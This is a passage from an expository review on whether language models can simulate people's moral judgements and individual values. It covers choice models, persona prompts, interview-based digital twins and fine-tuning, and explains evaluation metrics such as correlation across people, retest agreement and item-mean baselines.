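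The models mostly agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking. They agreed less often when the patients differed only in number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even favoured the patient with fewer. In a further experiment, different attributes favoured different patients. People generally gave youth more weight than light drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker who'd had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' other attributes.

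Dickerson and colleagues also offered a coin flip as a third choice. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little.

Fine-tuning partly corrected the models' errors in predicting people's decisions. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct. It learned how much weight people gave to drinking and dependents, though a simple decision tree fitted to the same data did about as well. Including a few of a person's choices in the prompt wasn't enough to recover that person's preferences. The fine-tuned models also began choosing to flip a coin, which none of them had done before. But more than 60% of their flips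 were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

One objection to all these comparisons is that they expect a single model to vary like a crowd, when one person asked about the same kidney 60 times would probably give much the same answer each time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital or a website would show one model's answers to many people, so the spread of its answers matters in practice. That's a good reason to worry about deploying such a model, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about disagreement among people.

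In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues asked models directly how people's answers would be distributed. Instead of sampling a verdict on the doctor 100 times, a researcher can ask the model what percentage of Americans would choose each point on the scale, or what the mean and standard deviation of their ratings would be. These prompts recovered the range of human answers better than repeated sampling did. The models also predicted fairly well how much people would disagree, but they estimated their own errors poorly. A researcher who only wants to know how divided the public is may therefore get a better estimate by asking the model about the public once than by simulating 100 people.

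The newest model that Dillion and colleagues tested was an August 2025 version of GPT-5, and most of the other evidence comes from older models, even in papers published in 2026. The uniformity has persisted across these studies. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes "near-robotic" consistency across dilemmas in every model it covers, and treats this as abnormal by human standards. Nobody has yet shown whether it holds for the models released this autumn.

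### The same verdict for different reasons

Models can agree with people about an act but explain their verdicts quite differently. Russo and colleagues grouped the values mentioned in the written reasons for each verdict, reducing 3,783 expressions to 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' reasons and 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

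The researchers then tried to widen the models' range. For each topic, they estimated how often commenters appealed to each of the 60 values. They used these frequencies to sample a separate value profile for each answer, usually a few values with weights adding up to 1, such as honesty 0.5, care 0.3 and freedom 0.2. They put the profile in the model's prompt and told the model to judge the dilemma accordingly. The average gap between human and model verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement.

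In the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. That is almost suspiciously small, because two random groups of 32 people from an evenly split public would typically differ by about 10 points by chance. The value frequencies also came from comments in the same dataset, so the method needs a test on dilemmas that weren't used to build the profiles. Passing that test would show that the method can reproduce the mix of views in a group, but not that it can tell which person holds which view.

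*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares how people and five language models rate a doctor's character and motives. In the scenario, the doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The human ratings came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people, and the models used the same six-point scales.

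For the version given to the smaller sample, the models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation is calculated from only four averages, one for each action the doctor might take, and can be misleading. For example, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated a doctor who went to the newspaper no better than one who kept silent.

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud than of one who didn't, but they didn't think she cared more about helping others. Their ratings of that motive barely changed (−0.01 points), while the five models' ratings rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in the doctor who reported, by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings showed no consistent change. People allowed for the possibility that a whistleblower does the right thing partly to hurt a colleague. Rescaling the ratings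 wouldn't fix this mismatch, because the ratings differ on why the doctor acted.

### Answering as a member of a group

Researchers often try to reproduce the variety in people's moral judgements by giving models personas, such as a 60-year-old woman or a conservative. Suppose real conservatives and liberals differ by 0.5 points in how harshly they judge an act. A model whose conservative and liberal personas differ by only 0.1 points has flattened that difference, while one whose personas differ by 1.5 points in the same direction has exaggerated it, which is moral stereotyping. To tell which error a model has made, a researcher needs ratings of the same act from real conservatives and liberals.

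The evidence suggests that models flatten differences by age and gender. Wu and Dreher gave their models personas with an age, a gender and student status. Changing a persona's age by 15.7 years, the gap between their two human samples, moved ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. They couldn't compare this with the effect of age on people, because the published data didn't include individual participants' ages. Russo and colleagues gave models ages and genders that matched the forum's users, and in another version added political leanings inferred from users' posting histories. Both versions did slightly worse than OpenAI's models with no persona.

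In the 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above 0.93 with the averages for each gender and age group. A single set of ratings can correlate that well with every group only if the groups largely agree about the scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model can tell the groups apart.

Politics and personality have larger effects. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. The models judged 131 disputes on a scale from 1 (blame the author) to 5 (blame the others). The researchers had chosen disputes with an average human score of 3. In three of the four models, every persona group averaged below 3, meaning they all blamed the author more than the others, though by different amounts. Authoritarian-right personas blamed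 the author most and libertarian-left personas least.

The models' conservative personas also gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while their liberal personas gave more weight to care and fairness. Moral psychologists report differences in the same direction between real conservatives and liberals. Liu and colleagues compared their results with that literature rather than with people who had judged the same disputes, so they can't say whether the differences were the right size. A model trained on many descriptions of conservatives could give a stereotypically conservative judgement in every case, including those where real conservatives disagree.

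A model can also match the world average and still be wrong about individual countries. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and found large differences between countries. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* applies the same approach to chatbots. According to Dillion and colleagues, later work of this kind finds that models often come close to the world's overall preferences. But if 80% of people in one country would spare the pedestrian and 40% in another, a model that gives the average of 60% is wrong about both. Telling the model which country to answer for doesn't reliably help. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kwok and others in which models failed to reproduce cultural differences even when the researchers gave them different personas.

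## How is a model of one person's values built?

A model of one person's values has to start from material that person supplies, such as their choices, their answers to a questionnaire or a long conversation. Telling a language model that someone is a 60-year-old conservative only gives it a group to imitate. The oldest methods for using material from the person don't need a language model.

### Fitting weights to choices

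A choice model is a formula that predicts which of two options a person will pick. For the kidney cases in the previous section, a researcher would ask one person to choose between many different pairs of patients. The model assumes that each feature of a patient, such as age, adds a fixed amount per unit to that patient's score, or takes a fixed amount away:

U = (a × age) + (d × daily drinks) + (k × dependents)

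The weights a, d and k describe the person choosing. The probability that she gives the kidney to patient A over patient B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In this invented example, the person's weights are −0.04 per year of age, −0.5 per daily drink and +0.6 per dependent.

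| Feature | Patient A | Points for A | Patient B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 55 | −2.20 | 32 | −1.28 |
| Daily drinks | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Dependents | 2 | +1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (U) | | −1.00 | | −1.78 |

Patient A's score is 0.78 higher, so the person chooses A with a probability of about 0.69. The ratios between the weights show her trade-offs. For example, one dependent makes up for 15 years of age, since 0.6 / 0.04 = 15. Larger weights make her choices more predictable. Tripling all three would leave her trade-offs unchanged but raise the probability of choosing A to 0.91.

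Nobody knows a real person's weights, so a computer searches for the ones that make her recorded choices most probable. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this separately for each of 1.3 million people who had used the Moral Machine website. They used a slightly different curve from the formula above. Their 23 features included whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single set that a driverless car could apply in a split second.

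Each person had made only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights, so very different sets of weights could fit the same person's choices equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few. They also tested the method on groups of 20 artificial voters whose true weights they knew. The estimated weights produced the right group decision 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% with 100. On the real data, decisions between two options based on the averaged weights agreed 98.2% of the time with a vote among the individual models. This shows that averaging the weights rarely changes the group's decision, but not that any individual model was right about its person.

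Errors in individual models may cancel out in a collective decision, but they matter if the aim is to model one person. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) treats models of individual Moral Machine participants as too inaccurate and fits one model per country instead. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also uses countries as its voters.

Asking each person more questions helps. In a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, many participants made as many as 100 choices, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Choosing the questions carefully also helps. If someone prefers patient A in the table, two dependents and one drink fewer outweigh 23 years of age for her. A program can discard every set of weights that implies otherwise, then pick the next pair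 of patients to narrow down the rest.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for heart transplants and needed about 40 questions per person. It asked people to compare the results of whole allocation policies, including deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant, because people may know what they want a system to achieve without knowing which patient it should favour.

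### Rules that don't fit the weights

Suppose the person in the example always chooses a parent over someone without children. Her weights don't reflect this rule. Between an 80-year-old with one child and a childless 20-year-old, neither of whom drinks, the weights imply a probability of only 0.14 that she chooses the parent.

A larger weight on dependents would keep every parent ahead of every patient without children, but it could get her choices between two parents wrong. If patients are between 20 and 80 and have at most four drinks a day, age and drinking together can shift the comparison by at most 4.4 points, so any weight above 4.4 is enough. Because the model multiplies that weight by the number of children, it would then choose a parent of three over a parent of one at least about 99% of the time, whatever their ages and drinking habits. Her rule doesn't cover a choice between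 two parents, and she might well prefer the younger one.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model a person's choices by transforming each feature of a patient before adding up the points. They draw on interviews about who should get a kidney from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which some people cared only whether a patient had any dependents. If the model records dependents as yes or no, a large weight can represent this rule without favouring bigger families. The transformation of one feature can also depend on another, so a model could count dependents only for patients who don't drink heavily.

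Other people in those interviews counted how many features favoured each patient. In the table, counting favours A by two features to one, and the weights also favour A. If A were 80, counting would still favour A, but the weights would slightly favour B. A researcher can only find out which method someone uses by asking about cases where the two give different answers. Cousins and colleagues report that their models predicted kidney choices at least as well as earlier ones and also let a reader see the rule.

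A practical reason to keep using simple weights is that some simplification is unavoidable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences could take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to learn them could grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

Choice models also usually assume that a person's weights stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which patient should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some cases with the patients and features in a different order. People almost always repeated their choices in uncontroversial cases, but in controversial ones they departed from their usual choice around 10% to 18% of the time, especially when they found the decision difficult.

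The formula gives probabilities, so it allows for some wavering. But Boerstler and colleagues also found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people changed how they decided. A model fitted to one session would not capture that change.

The researcher also has to list the relevant features in advance. The Moral Machine includes gender and profession, which many people think should be irrelevant, but omits the probability and severity of the harm. A choice model of Joan's verdict on the lying doctor might have features for whether he lied and how long the patient had to live. If her verdict depends on whether the patient had asked for the truth, a model without that feature can't represent this, whatever its weights.

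### Describing the person in a prompt

A researcher can write a persona prompt by describing the person and the new case in ordinary language, without listing features. Park and colleagues built five simulated versions of each participant that differed only in the description in the prompt. The shortest description gave the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Another was a paragraph in which participants introduced themselves as they would to a stranger. The other three used survey answers, an interview transcript averaging about 6,500 words, or both.

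The current version of their study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers instruct the model to answer "exactly as this person would", based only on what it can infer from the material. They add up to four survey questions with their answer options, and the model returns one answer to each.

Questionnaires can provide a lot of material for a model. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering more than 500 questions. These included 279 on personality, 85 testing cognitive abilities and 34 on economic preferences. Some of the personality scales measure traits close to values, such as empathy, concern for the environment, and individualism. The researchers build a simulated twin of each person from these answers and hold out the person's responses to a set of psychology experiments.

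A model can use this material to answer a question in two ways. It may find the answer already stated, which Park and colleagues call direct retrieval. For example, a participant who says she is too disabled to work when asked about her health has also answered a question about employment. If the answer isn't there, the model has to infer it by combining what the person said with general knowledge about people. One participant described herself as "very liberal or progressive" in almost all situations, which suggests she opposes the death penalty.

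Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read interviews with 200 participants and look for the answers to 150 survey questions. The interviews stated the answer to about 10% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41%. For questions on social and moral attitudes, the figures were 1% and 24%. These labels come from one model, but they suggest that a simulation's correct answers about a person's morality mostly don't come from copying the interview.

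But inference can be wrong about people who are atypical. The guess about the death penalty relies on what liberals usually think, so it would be wrong about a liberal who supports it. The model uses general knowledge to fill gaps in a transcript with what is typical, and the gaps are largest for moral questions. The interviews still helped somewhat on questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied. Park and colleagues don't fully know why.

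A model given a person's survey answers can see one very similar to the answer it has to predict. For example, when the model had to predict whether a person thought sex before marriage was wrong, its prompt still contained that person's answer to the same question about teenagers of 14 to 16. Park and colleagues therefore also tried removing the whole group of related questions. A model that predicts one answer about sexual morality from another may have learned little about how the person would judge a lie.

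A persona prompt also has no weights that a reader can inspect. The model can explain its answer, but the explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what determined the answer.

### Borrowing answers from similar people

A researcher can also predict Joan's answer to a new question from the answers of people who resemble her. This requires many other people who have answered that question and the ones Joan has answered. The program counts how many answers each person shares with Joan, then copies the closest match's answer or takes a majority vote among several close matches.

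Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Delphi, compared this method with persona prompts in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024). They turned about 93,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death". Each prompt contained 50 to 200 of one person's sentences, and the model had to choose that person's position on 39 held-out questions.

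When the researchers grouped the possible answers into broad positions, GPT-4o chose the right position 63.5% of the time with 200 sentences in its prompt. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 65.0%. A vote among the respondents who matched most closely scored 73.7% when they were drawn from the whole pool, and 70.4% when they were drawn from only 1,600 people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better, but the result shows how much information other people's answers contain.

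Matching assumes that people who have agreed on many questions will agree on the next one. This works badly for someone with an unusual combination of values. Suppose most people who are as strict about honesty as Joan condemn the doctor. Matching will use their vote to predict that she condemns him too, even if she explains at length in her interview why she doesn't. It doesn't use her explanation, and it can't predict her answer to a question that nobody in the pool has answered.

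### Training on one person's words or on other people's answers

Fine-tuning for an individual can mean two very different things. One is to train a language model on Joan's own letters, emails and diaries. This requires a lot of her writing and assumes that the writing shows her values. The model is trained to predict her next word, so it may learn her favourite phrases and subjects more readily than her moral views. If Joan has never written about illness or lying, her writing contains little direct evidence of how she would judge the doctor, and a model could sound just like her but still get her verdict wrong.

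The other approach is to train the model on other people's answers to the questions whose answers it must predict for Joan. Park and colleagues divided their participants into five groups, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The model saw how hundreds of other people had answered the target questions, but never saw a test participant's own answers to them.

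This makes the task much easier. From a thousand people's interviews and verdicts on the doctor, a model might learn that most people condemn him, but that people who have nursed a dying parent do so less often. When it is then given Joan's interview, it can use what she said about her father's illness to predict her verdict. A model with only a persona prompt has no such examples to show how people usually judge the doctor or whether her father's illness is relevant.

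This training raised Qwen's accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model was given interviews and survey answers. Jiang and colleagues found a larger gain with a small Llama model, which went from 54.3% to about 73.6% on their grouped questions. A vote among the closest matches scored almost exactly the same, so the training may have mostly taught the model which answers tend to go together, which is also the information that matching uses.

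Neither result shows how well such a model would predict Joan's answer to a question that nobody has answered. Training can also reduce errors without making a model better at telling people apart. In games where participants divided real money, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models came closer to people's choices on average but predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

### Stated values, reasons and conduct

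The method also determines what kind of evidence the model receives about a person. Questionnaires mainly record stated values. If Joan ticks "very important" beside honesty, the model receives her description of herself, which may be more flattering than her behaviour. Toubia and colleagues included 13 questions from a scale that measures people's tendency to present themselves favourably.

Interviews also provide people's reasons, but these don't always improve predictions. Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models people's choices about heart transplants and their written explanations, and none of the models predicted further choices more accurately than the simple weights did. But all the choices in that study were trade-offs between the same few objectives, so the earlier choices already provided most of the information needed to predict later ones. Reasons might help more with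 a new kind of case, such as the doctor's lie, where a model has no similar choices to learn from.

Choosing between two imaginary patients has no consequences for the chooser, so even choice data may not show what someone would do in a hospital. The money games are closer to real conduct, because participants could keep what they didn't give away. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt didn't improve predictions of choices in these games. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, which earlier research has used to predict later behaviour.

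Records of conduct leave out the reasons for it, though. Joan's employment record would show that she resigned, but not that her employer had asked her to sign false delivery notes. Even someone who knew about the notes couldn't tell whether she resigned out of honesty or fear of getting caught. She gave a reason in her interview, but she gave it in hindsight, and it may not have been her reason at the time.

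## How can we tell whether a simulation captures a person or only the average?

Researchers test a model of a person, however it was built, by comparing its answers to held-out questions with the person's own. They can score this comparison in several ways, and two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Five people and four models

Suppose five people rate an act from 1 (very wrong) to 7 (perfectly acceptable). Their ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, and the 7 is Joan's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use a common score for such predictions:

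accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale)

An error is the distance between the predicted rating and the real one. Model A predicts 2 for everybody. Its errors are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5, which average 1.4. The range of the scale is 7 − 1 = 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.4/6 = 0.77. Model B predicts 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7. It is two points too high for four people and exactly right about Joan, so its average error is 1.6 and its accuracy is 0.73. Model A scores higher, although it doesn't distinguish between the five people and is five points too low for Joan.

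A correlation across the five people gives the opposite ranking. The formula is the one used earlier for scenarios, with people in their place, and it measures whether those who gave higher ratings also received higher predictions. Model B correlates with the people at 0.98. Model A has no correlation, because its predictions don't vary. Two more models complete the picture:

| Model | Predictions | Average prediction | Exact matches | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
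|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 of 5 | 0.77 | none |
| B | 3, 4, 4, 5, 7 | 4.6 | 1 of 5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 1 of 5 | 0.73 | none |
| D | 7, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 1 of 5 | 0.60 | −0.23 |

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of fidelity. A model has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction matches the average human answer, which is 3 here, so models C and D both have it. Distributional fidelity also requires the predictions to be spread out like the human answers. Model D has this because it produces exactly the right five ratings, but it assigns them to the wrong people. Individual fidelity requires each person's predicted difference from the average to match that person's real difference. Model B comes closest, though its average is 1.6 points too high.

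Model B's error is also the easiest to correct. A researcher who has some real answers can see that the predictions run 1.6 points high and subtract 1.6 from each, which raises the accuracy to 0.89. The same correction turns model A into model C and lowers its accuracy. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that human data can correct a model's average error but can't create information about individuals that its predictions lack. The correction may also have to be recalculated for each topic, since *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2025 study by Boelaert and others in which the direction of the models' bias varied unpredictably between topics.

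Real models can behave very much like model A. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 30 people answered the questionnaire item "I don't like changes" on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers ranged from 1 to 4, with an average of 2.07. One model gave the answer 2 in 552 of 560 attempts. Its average almost matched the human one, but its answers gave no information about which people dislike change.

### Baselines and retest agreement

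Random answers scored 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues, so an accuracy of 0.77 is less impressive than it sounds. A score needs at least one comparison with a method that uses no information about the person.

For questions with a fixed set of options, the usual comparison is the modal-answer baseline, which gives everyone the most common answer. On the General Social Survey questions in the interview study, Park and colleagues found that random guessing matched 35% of people's answers and the modal answer matched 59.3%. For rating scales, the equivalent baseline is the item mean, which is the average human answer to the question.

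People don't always repeat their own answers. When Park and colleagues asked the same questions two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Researchers often treat such retest agreement as a ceiling and divide a model's accuracy by it, which can make the model look better than it is. A model that matched 70% of answers would score 88% on this measure, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75%. The model would close only about half the gap between that baseline and retest agreement.

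A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than her own retest agreement, so retest agreement isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose Joan gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because a slip in either answer can cause a mismatch, while the model is wrong only when she slips in the answer it is predicting.

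### Across questions or across people

A correlation between twins and people can be calculated across questions for one person or across people for one question. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are 2, 3, 5 and 6, and Joan's ratings are 1, 6, 4 and 7. The second act is the doctor's lie. A program that predicted the four averages for every person would correlate with Joan at 0.69 across the four questions, because most people agree that some acts are worse than others. On the question about the doctor, the same program would have no correlation across people, because it predicts 3 for everybody.

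In real data, correlations across questions are much higher than correlations across people. Ahn and colleagues took 1,567 people from the studies by Peng and colleagues and correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions. The average correlation was 0.35, and it rose to 0.415 when they replaced the twin's answers with other people's average answers. The twins' average correlation across people, calculated for one question at a time, was 0.20 in the studies by Peng and colleagues. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, also found higher correlations across questions than across people, with every model and kind of personal information they tried.

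A correlation across questions is a fair measure if a researcher wants to learn which acts Joan thinks are worse than others, but the researcher needs the correlation across people to learn whether Joan is more forgiving than her brother.

Simulated people can also reproduce an experiment's average result without capturing the differences between individuals. People choose differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. In data that Wang and colleagues analysed, this framing shifted people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their simulated twins' choices by 0.94. The twins replicated the effect, but they would have done so even if they had been shuffled within each group. To compare individuals who had seen the same wording, Wang and colleagues subtracted each group's average from its members' answers. The correlation between people and their twins was then 0.003.

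Across the experiments Wang and colleagues examined, the median correlation of this kind was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect ran in the opposite direction to people's, so twins can partly capture individual differences while getting the average wrong, as well as the reverse. Wang and colleagues also calculated that, even with unlimited predictions, twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. Even at 0.26, using twins would help a researcher no more than recruiting about 7% more people.

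### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that proposed language models as stand-ins for people and tested them. By their criteria, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with individuals' own answers to several questions. They report that none of the six compared its model with the item mean (the average answer to each question), so they made that comparison themselves with predictions from four public datasets.

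| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Individual deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210 (210 social science experiments) | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| American election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

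In every dataset, predicting each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than using the model. The accuracy formulas differ slightly between datasets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Toubia and colleagues built the Twin-2K-500 personas, and the election data come from Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples.

The last column covers individual deviations, the differences between people's answers and the item mean. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human item mean from each real answer and each prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. A score of 100% would mean the predicted differences rose and fell exactly with the real ones. The scores ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

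The models did use some of the information they had about each person. When the researchers matched the predictions from Peng and colleagues' studies to the wrong participants, the figure fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 repetitions.

Low scores could simply mean that people answer erratically, in which case no model could do better. Repeated answers can settle this. Each answer is a sum of four parts:

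answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific deviation + noise

Suppose the average rating of the doctor is 3. Joan rates everything half a point higher than other people do, is 3 points more lenient about this act in particular, and felt half a point more generous that day. Her answer is 3 + 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 7. If we asked her again next month, her general tendency (0.5) and question-specific deviation (3) would stay the same, but the noise (the final 0.5) would change.

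A single answer doesn't show how much of a person's deviation from the average is stable and how much is noise, but we can estimate both shares across a group. In Twin-2K-500, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of deviations was 0.612. If noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on the next, this means that 61.2% of the variance in individual deviations was stable.

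| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by GPT-4.1-mini | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Question-specific deviation | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The model therefore missed most of what was stable about people. Their own earlier answers, which the model never received, recovered 58% of the question-specific part and would have recovered more if they hadn't contained noise.

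This accounting also explains how two tests of twins built from the same records could produce opposite results. Toubia and colleagues got an encouraging result by comparing their twins' accuracy with people's retest accuracy, while Peng and colleagues got a discouraging one using correlations across people. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first test, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each item reached 92.6%.

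### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

More information about a person helped. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1's answers explained 0.1% of the variance in individual deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with the full survey record. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't improve on that.

Newer models did no better. With the full record, GPT-5 explained 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1% and DeepSeek 3.4%. The comparison with 4.4% slightly favors GPT-4.1, because that figure comes from a run in which it always gave its most likely answer. Under the default setting, which adds some randomness, GPT-4.1 explained 3.1%, about the same as the others.

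Like model D, fine-tuned models matched the spread of people's answers better but predicted individuals less well. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. Its predictions for a typical question then spread 93% as widely as people's answers, up from 63%, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini lowered the same measure from 5.7 points to 0.5. Predictions of the average answer to each question also got worse.

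Fine-tuning helped Socrates on questions covered by its training, but the gain did not carry over to new questions, which a simulated Joan would most often have to answer. One version explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on the 170 studies in its training data and 0.7% on 40 studies it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.8% on those 40.

The type of question mattered more than any of these changes. Twin-2K-500 includes ten questions about whether participants support particular policies. On these, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 of the roughly 56 percentage points of stable, question-specific variance. On 29 questions outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 of about 50 points. The model therefore had almost as much to recover on the second set, even though those answers contained about twice as much noise (roughly 48% of the variance in deviations, against 25%).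 One plausible explanation is that the record includes someone's party and ideology, which have an obvious bearing on policies but little bearing on the psychological experiments that supplied most of the other questions.

Ten further questions asked participants what percentage of the public supported each policy. On these, the model recovered only 1.5 of about 34 points. They used a scale from 0 to 100 and the other questions used a five-point scale, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, this is the closest these data come to testing whether a model reproduces a person's beliefs about public opinion.

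### How far the result reaches

Ahn and colleagues also fitted ridge regression to the survey records used for the personas. This older statistical method gives each item in a person's record a weight and keeps the weights small so that chance patterns don't dominate. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. The records therefore contained a good deal of information about individuals that the language models' predictions didn't reflect.

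However, the regression had the advantage of learning its weights from other participants' answers to the target question, which a model with only a persona prompt never receives. The comparison shows that the records contained the information, but not that a model could have found it without those examples. Even the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500. The information needed to explain the rest might be missing from the records, or present in a form that simple weights can't capture.

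The item mean has a similar advantage, since nobody can calculate it until other people have answered the question. For a new question, a model's estimate of the average may be the only one available. These estimates were fairly accurate in the studies by Peng and colleagues, where the models' average predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.77 across 133 questions.

The claim that models recover a tenth of the question-specific part comes from testing GPT-4.1-mini on one dataset of 49 questions. More than 20 of those questions came from experiments on biases in judgement, and few resemble the case of the lying doctor. Peng and colleagues asked each question once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume the same stable share of 61.2% for those studies. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

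"Question-specific" differences include much of what we would call a person's values as well as their quirks, because a general tendency here means only a habit of giving higher or lower answers to everything. If Joan puts mercy first, she will rate some acts higher than other people do and others lower, and these differences largely cancel out in her average. The low recovery is therefore more worrying for a model of someone's morality, but the missing part may also be more orderly, and so more predictable, than the name suggests.

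Ahn and colleagues' analysis doesn't include interview-based twins. Their literature review classifies Park and colleagues' interview study, but they don't score its predictions. They also cite an early version of the study. In the current version, the interview-based simulations clearly beat the modal-answer baseline. This doesn't contradict the findings from the four datasets, because exact matches on survey options and closeness on a rating scale are different scores. But whether those findings hold for interview-based twins still needs testing.

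### When a twin's score measures a trait

Researchers often add up the answers to a questionnaire and treat the total as a measure of something, such as honesty or openness to experience. Suppose Joan and her twin both score 18 out of 20 on an honesty questionnaire. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, sets further conditions for interpreting the twin's 18 the same way as Joan's. Zhang and Ma organise these conditions around two older ideas, nomothetic span and construct representation.

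Nomothetic span is the pattern of relations between a score and other measures. In Schwartz's theory of values, for example, people who rank benevolence high tend to rank power low. If twins' benevolence scores matched people's but showed no such relation, they would not be measuring the same thing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests relations of this kind and reports average errors of only 0.08 to 0.10 in the correlations between answers and independent measures, but some errors were larger. One choice between gambles had a correlation of about 0.28 with arithmetic skill in people, but about 0.11 in an OpenAI model with demographic profiles.

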